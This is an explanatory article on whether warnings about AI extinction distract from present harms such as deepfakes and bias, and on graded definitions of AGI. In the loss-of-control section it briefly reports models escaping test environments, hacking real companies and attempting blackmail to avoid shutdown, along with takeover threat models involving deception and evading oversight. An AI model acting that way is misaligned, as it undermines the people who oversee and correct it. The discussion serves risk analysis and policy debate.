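# Existential Risk in Debates about AGI, and Whether a Graded Definition of AGI Balances It against Near-Term Risk

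## What do existential risk, near-term risk and AGI mean in this debate?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system at least as capable as a human at most cognitive tasks. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several other companies are trying to build one. Some researchers, including some at those companies, think such a system could kill everyone or permanently end human control over the future. Others regard that prospect as remote or confused, and object that it distracts politicians from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions, fraud and sexual deepfakes (fake pornographic images of real people). The dispute matters for laws and company policies because legislators and safety teams have limited time and must decide which dangers to address first. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed defining AGI by levels, partly to keep attention on nearer risks.

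### Severity, timing and evidence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition of existential risk in 2002 as a risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, breaks this into two conditions: the outcome must be transgenerational in scope, affecting everyone alive and all the generations that could follow, and terminal in intensity. Extinction meets both conditions, as would a world in which people survive but can never again govern themselves. A world war fought with conventional weapons does not, because humanity could recover. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, calls this threshold "incredibly and unnecessarily high", since mass suffering across the planet can fall below it.

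Work on AI policy often uses a lower threshold than existential risk. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) counts a risk as extreme if it could kill tens of thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also includes political disruption on a similar scale, such as war between states or the widespread disempowerment of publics and governments. A disaster that killed 50,000 people would be extreme by this definition, but human extinction would kill roughly 160,000 times as many.

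Many of the probabilities quoted fall somewhere in that gap, and they do not all measure the same thing. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped to develop modern AI, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a future that goes "really, really badly" at one in four, as quoted in Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). In a 2022 survey that Shevlane and colleagues cite, 36% of AI researchers thought it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, though those respondents could still have expected humanity to survive.

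Near-term risk covers risks of any severity from AI systems that exist now or that people expect within a few years. Present harm is a narrower term for the damage that AI systems already do.

Contrasting "existential" with "near-term" risk is confusing because "existential" describes severity and "near-term" describes time of arrival, so a single risk can be both. People also often use these terms to argue about a third scale, strength of evidence. For example, a critic who dismisses extinction as a long-term worry frequently means that nobody has observed anything like it, an objection that would still apply if the danger were due next year.

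Some of the people most worried about extinction now think it could happen soon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, report his warning alongside two others and describe such warnings as "impossible to validate or appraise". The outcome he warns of is both severe and near in time, but his estimate rests mostly on his own judgement.

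Six risks, as they stood in December 2026, show how far the scales can come apart. Several of the placements are open to argument.

| Risk | Severity | Time of arrival | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Grave for victims; well below extreme | Now | Strong: real victims |
| Unauthorised cyberattacks by AI systems | Limited so far; extreme if they disabled power or banking | Now | Strong for break-ins at companies; weak for national damage |
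| Mass job loss | Possibly extreme; societies could recover | Next few years, disputed | Contested |
| Biological attack with AI's help | Extreme; existential only in the worst cases | Possibly within a few years | Indirect: mainly tests of what models can do |
| Permanent authoritarian rule through AI surveillance | Existential if it really were permanent | Tools exist now | Strong for the tools; speculative for permanence |
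| Loss of control over a self-improving AI | Existential | From a few years to never | Theory, expert judgement and misbehaviour in tests |

Loss of control is the clearest case of a risk that could be both near and existential. The evidence for it has grown but remains partial. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) lists reports of advanced models that broke out of test environments and hacked real companies, and of models that tried to blackmail fictional supervisors in simulations to avoid shutdown. Such incidents are good evidence that current systems sometimes act against instructions, but much weaker evidence that a future system could defeat every human attempt to stop it, which an existential outcome would require.

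### Three causes of harm

Researchers also sort AI risks by cause. Misuse is harm from what people do with a system. For example, a terrorist group might get workable instructions for a biological weapon from a chatbot. Misalignment is harm from a system that pursues aims its makers did not intend. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2024), the Google DeepMind paper that defines AGI by levels, gives the example of an AI that outperforms its operators on a broad range of tasks and deceives them to reach a badly specified goal. Structural risk comes from AI's effects on economies and states, and can arise even when every system works as designed and nobody abuses it. For instance, if one country built far more capable AI than its rivals, the military advantage could destabilise relations between them.

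None of these causes implies a particular size of harm. Misuse can produce anything from a single faked picture to a pandemic. Shevlane and colleagues confined their proposals to misuse and misalignment because testing a model gives less insight into structural risks, which depend heavily on the society around it. They also left out harm from models that do important tasks badly, for which they expected existing tests of accuracy and robustness to be most relevant. Some of the present harms that critics have in mind belong in this last group. For example, a faulty model can wrongly reject a loan application without anyone misusing it and without having aims of its own.

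### AGI as a single endpoint

Mark Gubrud first used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article about military technology, and the computer scientists Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised it in their field from 2001. People have never agreed on what it means. Morris and colleagues compare nine definitions, some of which differ widely.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Legg defines it as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. The charter sets a higher standard because a system must outperform people, not just match them. It also requires autonomy and counts only economically valuable work, while Legg's definition has neither restriction. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig used a much looser standard, arguing that the leading chatbots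 of that year were already AGI because they could handle so many topics and tasks.

These definitions differ, but each sets a single threshold that a system either meets or doesn't. None of them covers what happens after a system crosses it. The best-known answer to that question is an argument that the mathematician I. J. Good put forward in an early form in 1965. AI research is a cognitive task, so a machine that can do most cognitive tasks can probably do AI research. It could then help build a better machine, which would be even better at AI research. This loop, called recursive self-improvement, might carry AI far beyond human ability before anyone had learned to control it.

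Each step is open to challenge. Research needs chips, experiments and time, and greater intelligence may not make up for a shortage of them. Each round of improvement might also yield less than the one before. Great ability doesn't by itself give a machine harmful aims, so the case for extreme risk also needs an argument about how hard it is to specify and instil good ones. Someone who accepts every step has reason to treat AGI as the point at which extreme risk begins, and Morris and colleagues note that some people use the concept this way. Those who doubt that repeated self-improvement would go very far will see AGI as another large advance in computing, with the kinds of harm that such advances bring.

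An endpoint is also of little use to policymakers if people can't agree whether AI has reached it. On 22 November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence (AI that outperforms every human on a wide range of tasks) "is arriving". Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’* reports that Musk posted the same day that it "has arrived". The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted by Common Dreams, saw no risk of superintelligence arriving and thought the danger was "technofascists" who would use the software.

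Wang's post responded to a claim by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, that he had used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, noted that nobody had yet checked the proof. Even a correct proof would be a superhuman result in only one field, whereas superintelligence, as usually defined, requires superhuman ability across many fields.

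### How extinction entered the debate

Warnings about superintelligent machines first reached a wide audience in 2014. Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence* that summer, Musk said in October that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, and Stephen Hawking told the BBC in December that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. All three were warning about machines that did not yet exist, and none of them ran a leading AI laboratory.

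In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and listed the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gave no date, probability or account of how extinction would happen, which made it easy for people with quite different fears to sign. An editorial in *Nature* soon objected that talk of doomsday distracted from the harm AI was already doing. In November 2023 the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that referred to possible "catastrophic" harm from the most capable models, as well as to bias and privacy.

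By September 2026, laboratory staff below the level of chief executive were warning of existential risk and saying how soon it might arrive. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. Hubinger publicly agreed, as did Samuel Marks, another research lead at the company, who thought that extinction or something similarly bad could happen within the next few years. VandeHei and Allen also report that critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of using such talk to raise their valuations and to attract regulation that would favour the dominant firms. This charge fits Coxon poorly, since someone trying to promote an employer is unlikely to resign. But the researchers' sincerity doesn't show that they are right. They may have seen unreleased models that justify their alarm, but outsiders had no way to check.

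A few days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower development and listed loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption together, without dividing them into near-term and long-term risks. In a sequel on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and that it would wait 14 days before using any newly trained model that "advances the frontier" for research on improving later ones. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that Amodei still considered a full halt "infeasible and undesirable". In the sequel, Amodei also objected to treating the danger as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, because the odds depend on how developers build AI and how societies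 govern it. If he is right, estimating the chance of doom as a single number means predicting human conduct as much as technology.

Politicians had also begun to discuss the risks together. Senator Bernie Sanders told the US Senate on 2 December 2026 that AI threatened the existence of the human race, and in the same speech he raised jobs, privacy, children's well-being and cyberattacks, according to IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*. He planned to reintroduce a bill in January to ban superintelligence and pause other advanced development until safety rules were in place. The Democrats were about to take control of Congress, as Associated Press reported two days later, while President Trump still favoured "self-policing" by the industry. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, still held that fears of an AI takeover were overblown and, according to TVW,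 named "capture and centralized control of AI" as the biggest danger.

### The proposal to define AGI by levels

The DeepMind proposal first appeared in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit. Morris and colleagues replace the single threshold with a scale, much as engineers grade self-driving cars. They rate a system by how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers, with artificial superintelligence (ASI) at the top, and they want to identify the risks that each level introduces. They accept that extreme scenarios deserve attention, but claim that levels can also help policymakers identify and prioritize risks "in the near-term and on the path to AGI". For that to work, risks have to appear at roughly the levels the paper assigns to them, and knowing a system's level has to change policymakers' priorities. The paper gives examples of risks at each level but no evidence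 about how policymakers respond. Its wording also separates extreme scenarios from near-term risks, although the levels have no dates attached and the highest might be only a few years away.

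## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that talk of existential risk reduces attention to present harms, or action on them. Part of the case for defining AGI by levels depends on it, because policymakers have less need of a definition that keeps nearer risks in view if extreme scenarios don't draw attention away from them. Critics of the extinction warnings often made this claim in 2023 and their opponents denied it, but few people on either side tested it.

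### What the critics claim

*Nature* published an editorial against "doomsday talk" in June 2023, shortly after the statement on extinction. The AI Now Institute, a research group on the social effects of AI, reproduces the editorial's two main objections in *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. *Nature*'s editors thought the image of an all-powerful machine pushes countries to compete over AI, which helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them. They also thought such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Amba Kak, the institute's director, told the journal that letters from industry leaders were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert in this conversation".

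In Scientific American in August 2023, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender called all-powerful machines that go rogue a "fantasy", and complained that people who believe in it cite company papers that outsiders can't check. OpenAI, for instance, would not describe the data on which it had trained GPT-4. In *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*, Hanna and Bender (2024) name the real threat as wrongful arrests, growing surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography, and routine discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. In 2026, Bender told the BBC that companies talk about danger to humanity so that people overlook environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

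*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a Noema essay by four AI researchers, gives a fuller account of how this distraction could happen. People and institutions have limited attention, and they take cues from each other about what deserves it. Heavy coverage of a rogue superintelligence could therefore draw the attention of regulators, the public and other researchers away from mass surveillance, disinformation and military misuse.

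Some of these claims are about motive and others about effect, but only the effect matters for the distraction hypothesis. A company might try to distract people and fail, and a sincere researcher might distract them without meaning to. Critics also disagree about what the companies gain. *Nature*'s editors expected extinction talk to weaken the case for regulation, whereas some critics of Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 accused them of using it to encourage regulation that would favour large firms. These accounts predict opposite changes in the law, so evidence for one would often count against the other.

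### The argument in premises

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuild the argument from its versions in newspapers, blogs and interviews. Their first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
- technology executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation;
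- AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
- political leaders concentrate their bills on possible future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harm AI causes today. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so a critic has to reject at least one.

Both premises are causal claims. Supporting the first requires evidence that extinction talk produced executives' influence and the rise in investment, not just that executives have a lot of influence or that investment rose in the same year as the warnings. The second requires evidence that this influence and investment led people to do less about present harms than they otherwise would have. The table lists evidence that would help establish each effect, along with Swoboda and colleagues' responses.

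| Claimed effect of extinction talk | Evidence that would support it | Response of Swoboda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Investment that rises after warnings, and not just after new products | ChatGPT's success explains both the investment and the alarm |
| Executives dominate policy debates | Executives gain more access where politicians worry about extinction than where they don't | Tobacco and energy executives had similar influence while playing risks down |
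| Companies steer debate towards the future | Companies raise future risks when they face rules about present harms | Google's chief executive publicly condemned biased images from its own model in 2024 |
| Politicians legislate for future AI | Bills on present harms stall when bills on extreme risks appear | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

The response on investment is persuasive. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, and a product that suddenly attracted millions of users explains this better than warnings that the technology might kill everyone. Google's embarrassment over its images is much weaker evidence, because a company can publicly apologise for a faulty product and still raise distant risks when it lobbies. The Californian example is mixed. The legislature spent time passing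 a bill on catastrophic risk, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. It also passed several bills on present harms that he signed, so it had room for both, though it might have passed more of them without the distraction.

Swoboda and colleagues also object to the second premise, because attention isn't always a fixed quantity. Someone who starts to worry about AI may take the time from an unrelated subject, and may then notice deepfakes too. They accept that some trade-offs are likely. For example, removing biased and toxic material from training data is a sensible response to discrimination, but on some accounts it would do nothing to reduce existential risk.

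They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. That is a fair verdict on the argument as critics have presented it, but a lack of evidence doesn't show that no distraction occurs. One of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI and organised an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in development.

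### Price's reply to *Nature*

The philosopher Huw Price thought that *Nature*'s editors had overlooked an elementary rule of risk management, that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He and Matthew Connelly first replied within weeks of the editorial, in *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023). *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) develops the argument.

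Emergency departments and criminal courts both assign the burden of proof according to which mistake would do more harm. Emergency departments accept many false alarms so as not to miss a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go so as not to convict the innocent. Wrongly dismissing a risk of extinction could lead to eight billion deaths, so Price puts the burden of proof on those who want to set the risk aside. He notes that some of them are leading figures in AI, but thinks that they too must ask how sure they are that they're right.

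Price takes commercial aviation as a crude guide to how low the bar should be. About three serious accidents a year, at roughly 100,000 flights a day, works out at around one accident in 10 million flights, and he would not accept a higher risk than that for a technology that could end the species. He also considers two objections:

- **Nobody can measure the probability.** Price replies that experts often have to work with rough estimates. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large trials to draw on either, and they were right.
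- **The rule would forbid almost anything.** Anyone could demand attention by imagining a sufficiently terrible disaster with a minute probability, a problem that philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price grants that this is reasonable in general, but points out that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from minute.

The rule is a good reason not to dismiss existential risk as "fearmongering", as *Nature*'s editors did, but it doesn't determine how much attention the risk should get. At one chance in 10 million, the expected loss among people now alive is 800 deaths, which would not outrank many present dangers. At one chance in 100, it is 80 million. The answer depends heavily on the probability, which is what the two sides disagree about. Someone who puts the chance of extinction near zero will see parliamentary time spent on it as a distraction, while someone who puts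 it at 10% will think that time overdue.

Price's rule can also count against extinction talk. *Nature*'s editors warned of an arms race in military AI that could lead to catastrophic conflict. Such a conflict would also be a disaster large enough to deserve attention even if it is unlikely, so warnings about all-powerful machines carry a serious risk if they encourage the race.

Price asks why people shouldn't care about both near and distant risks. He accepts that time and money are limited, and thinks a single community working on both would use them better. This is a recommendation about how people should behave, so a critic could accept all of it and still find that politicians who heard about extinction did less about bias.

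### Three experiments on public concern

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the hypothesis directly on members of the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 and preregistered all of them, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. The experiments had 10,800 participants in total, and nobody took part in more than one. Study 1, in February, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

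Each study had four groups. Three of them read five headlines, each with a short opening text. The first group read about AI as an existential threat, the second about what Hoes and Gilardi call immediate risks, which are mostly present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style or political slant would not affect the answers.

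Participants then rated AI's dangers on up to three measures. Capability was how likely they thought AI was to cause a problem or be able to cause it. Likelihood was the chance that the problem would occur within ten years, and impact was how significant it would be if it did. In Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi asked only about capability. They came to think this question mixed likelihood with impact, so they asked about those two separately in Study 2 and used all three measures in Study 3.

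The table gives the effect of the existential headlines compared with the control group, in points on the rating scale, with the adjusted P value in brackets. An ordinary P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three studies. With that many tests, researchers could expect three or four results below 0.05 by luck alone, so the adjustment raises the P values to compensate.

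| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28 (<0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1–5 | +0.18 (<0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 1–10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
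| Impact of immediate risks | 1–10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The existential headlines made people somewhat more likely to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. Most of the ratings for immediate risks also rose slightly, and in Study 1 the rise was statistically significant. These ratings should have fallen if the distraction hypothesis were true of public concern. The results suggest that alarm about one danger from AI can make people more concerned about others.

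The exception is the impact rating in Study 2. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower, with an adjusted P value of 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. One plausible explanation is contrast, since a biased hiring decision may look less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. This is the best experimental evidence for distraction, and narrowly missing the threshold is not a good reason to discard it.

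The fall in concern seen in Study 2 did not reappear in Study 3, where the same rating rose by 0.11 points. The unadjusted P value was 0.45, which implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4. Study 3 is therefore consistent with a small fall in concern, but not with one as large as in Study 2. The two studies differed in that Study 3 had no British participants and asked everyone to rate every statement, whereas participants in Study 2 rated one statement from each category. Even so, Study 3 was larger, and most of its results are evidence against distraction.

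Participants in Study 3 also considered immediate risks more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally, although human extinction would be far worse than any of the immediate harms. Many participants may have given scores near the top of the scale to anything that sounded bad. If so, the impact rating is a crude measure of whether reading about extinction makes other harms seem smaller.

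The experiments have wider limits too. Participants answered questions right after reading a few headlines, whereas critics worry about years of repetition. By February 2024 the control group had also lived through months of news about AI and extinction, so the comparison shows the effect of five more headlines, not of the coverage as a whole. Rating scales also let people express as much worry as they like about everything, while legislatures have limited sitting days, foundations have fixed budgets, and editors have one front page. Hoes and Gilardi's results don't show what happens where one concern has to displace another.

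### Which warnings move people to act

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, made people choose between messages about AI. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans a set of 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly selected messages and picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting their representative. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from giving every message a high score.

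Jobs scored highest, followed by children. Existential risk came last overall, and most demographic groups ranked it last or second to last. The paper's abstract overstates this by calling it the weakest theme "across all demographics", since people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six. Weapons of mass destruction scored moderately well, which suggests that severity alone doesn't put people off. They may respond better to a disaster they can picture.

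Trippenbach and colleagues work in advocacy and communications at the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They want to mobilise the public behind rules on AI, and they take existential risk seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want it to score badly. But they do favour campaigning on everyday harms, in the hope of winning audits, safety tests and liability rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks. The test supports campaigning on everyday harms better than it supports the hope that doing so will win such rules. It also has only three messages per theme, and one poorly received message lowered the whole score for mental health. People may also be wrong about what would make them sign a petition. In focus groups, participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

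Search data fit the same pattern. Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the extinction statement came out, but stayed very low compared with other topics, and the Bletchley summit that November had little effect on them. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when they rose alongside news coverage of the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had confided in a chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that search figures are volatile and don't necessarily predict lasting political interest.

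If warnings about extinction rarely move people to act, they are probably not diverting a large popular movement from other causes, but they may still influence the people who make decisions. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that when the public cares little about an issue, elites and institutions largely determine policy. In their June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, AI ranked below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. A few executives or advisers could therefore redirect policy without changing public opinion. Campaign groups could also waste their limited money on a theme that persuades few people, leaving less for work on present harms, and surveys of public worry would not detect this.

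A longer and more personal appeal can shift opinion more than a headline, at least among people who choose to hear it. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after a talk by Nate Soares at Harvard in March 2026. Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and argues that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, and the average rose by about six percentage points. Nine of the 15 people who knew little about the subject gave a higher estimate afterwards, while none of the ten self-described experts did. The study had no control group, the speaker co-wrote the paper, and people who attend a talk based on a book called *If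 Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are not typical of the public.

Kestin and Soares did not ask about present harms, so their survey shows that extinction talk can raise concern about extinction but cannot show whether it lowers concern about anything else. Before the talk, 93% of their respondents already agreed with the 2023 extinction statement. In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters, 70% agreed with the same statement. These figures are weak evidence that people put extinction first, because they can agree with the statement without giving up other concerns.

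All of these surveys predate the summer of 2026, when AI agents attacked real companies during tests. Trippenbach and colleagues had attributed the weakness of existential risk as a theme partly to its lack of connection to people's experience. The attacks provided a concrete example of loss of control, so the theme might score better now. They might equally have made people more worried about cyberattacks, a nearer danger, without making extinction seem any more real.

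### Legislatures, funders and newsrooms

American lawmakers paid much more attention to AI in 2023, the year that extinction became a public issue. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) report in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* that members of Congress proposed 181 bills related to AI that year, up from 88 in 2022. State legislators introduced 191, more than five times as many as the year before, and enacted 14. Many of the new laws dealt with present harms. For example, six states limited the use of AI to profile people, and three passed laws on AI-generated content and deepfakes in political advertising. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as safety standards.

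Local politicians showed a similar shift. Hatz and colleagues surveyed 524 elected county, town and city officials in spring 2022, and 504 in May and June 2023. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%. Across the two surveys, 83% expected AI to increase surveillance, 69% expected more misinformation, and 52% wanted audits for bias in hiring systems. Extinction warnings had not displaced these concerns by mid-2023.

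None of this rules out distraction. ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys and made every aspect of AI more prominent, so even a strong rise in concern about present harms could be smaller than it would have been without the extinction warnings. Counting bills also exaggerates legislative attention, since introducing one takes little effort and most never become law. A better test would compare similar legislatures that heard different amounts about extinction, and would measure hearings, staff time and enforcement budgets as well as bills.

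Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on an analysis from late 2023 that used search data and charitable grants to look for signs that existential risk was displacing other concerns. A regression estimated how searches about existential risk affected searches for 14 related topics, critics and organisations, controlling for general interest in AI. A rise of one standard deviation in existential-risk searches was associated with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for copyright, which is consistent with distraction. However, it was also associated with a rise of 0.4 in searches for Emily Bender and 0.3 for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero. The estimates assume that no other event affected both kinds of search, which is hard to believe in a year with so much AI news. Journalists may also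 have publicised the critics because they wanted someone to argue against the extinction warnings, in which case the publicity might have drawn little attention to the harms the critics study.

Funding for work on AI's present harms does not appear to have collapsed soon after the extinction warnings. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. It also gave $1.1 million over two years to the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Hanna works, after an earlier grant of $1 million over three years. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. But foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so their decisions in 2023 may reflect priorities they set before the warnings. A few grants to well-known groups are also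 weak evidence about smaller organisations, universities or government research budgets, where competition for money may be tighter.

There is less evidence about newsrooms. Hoes and Gilardi cite research on British headlines to support their view that alarmist coverage of AI often takes up existential themes. To show that this coverage draws attention away from present harms, a study would also have to find that it led newspapers to run fewer stories about those harms or to place them less prominently. Extinction stories could instead replace other coverage, such as product announcements.

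The Bletchley summit is the clearest sign that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights, civil rights and fairness together. The British government said it was not belittling problems such as bias and misinformation, but thought other international and domestic processes could handle them better. This division of labour is reasonable if those processes get the time and money they need, but the summit's agenda can't show whether they did.

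## Do existential and near-term risks call for different policies?

The British government's division of labour at Bletchley makes sense if existential risk and present harms have different causes and remedies, but less sense if present harms can lead to a catastrophe, or if a law that reduces one danger makes the other worse.

### How a present harm could contribute to a catastrophe

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that AI can make an existential catastrophe more likely long before anyone builds AGI. They take the term "existential risk factor" from the philosopher Toby Ord, who uses it for something that might not end humanity's prospects by itself but makes another threat more likely or harder to deal with. A great-power war is the usual example, because it could lead the countries involved to use nuclear or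 biological weapons.

Even a factor that raises existential risk only slightly can matter. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the coming century at one in ten. If competition between developers raised that chance by a tenth, to 11%, the added percentage point would be 100,000 times the one-in-10-million threshold that Price borrowed from aviation. Ord's figure is a personal judgement, so this calculation shows only how much a risk factor could matter.

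One of Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's causal chains links social media to a pandemic through misinformation. Social media companies use AI to choose posts that will keep people on the site. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite research showing that this favours angry and divisive material, and that polarised groups spread more misinformation. There is a lot of this research, but the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, call the research on social media's harms "inconclusive and contested".

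The false claims then have to change how people behave in an epidemic. A lot of misinformation about vaccines spread during the Covid-19 pandemic, much of it on social media. People who distrust health authorities are probably less willing to get vaccinated or wear a mask, but it is harder to show how much of that distrust came from algorithms and how much from politics or the authorities' own mistakes.

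After that, a far deadlier disease has to appear. AI might also help someone design it, though Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen admitted this was speculative when they wrote. Finally, the poor response has to turn a disaster that humanity would have survived into one that it doesn't. No direct evidence supports this last link, and there is some reason to doubt it, because people who ignored advice about Covid-19 might behave differently if a disease killed half of those it infected.

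A shorter chain starts with competition. If developers or states race each other, they may cut corners on safety, and if they are still doing so when they build AGI, they may lose control of it. Insiders now say openly that the race exists. After leaving Anthropic, Coxon said that even worried developers fear their rivals will get ahead if they slow down, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. The last step in the chain is again the weak one. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown.

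In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) complains of a "notable lack" of step-by-step accounts of how AI could get from its current abilities to a catastrophe.

### Catastrophe by accumulation

In these chains, a present harm makes some other threat worse. Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that many such harms could also add up to a catastrophe of their own. Under what she calls the decisive hypothesis, existential risk comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, typically a superintelligence escaping control. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until "a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

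The disruptions have to interact for this to happen. For example, a government might increase surveillance, citizens might resist, and the government might respond with more surveillance, until democratic institutions no longer work. Kasirzadeh's main illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and household devices give attackers a way into power and communication networks. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out parts of three continents. Markets crash and riots follow, mutual distrust makes it harder to restore order, and governments are too busy at home to help each other. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

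The scenario is coherent, but its trigger is itself an extreme event. Someone who thinks in terms of decisive risks could describe it as a huge cyberattack on a fragile world.

Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as Covid-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that crises spread quickly, but poor evidence that they become permanent, because economies recovered. She doesn't say how much accumulated damage would be too much, and calls for simulations and monitoring to find out. The hypothesis will be hard to test until somebody does that work.

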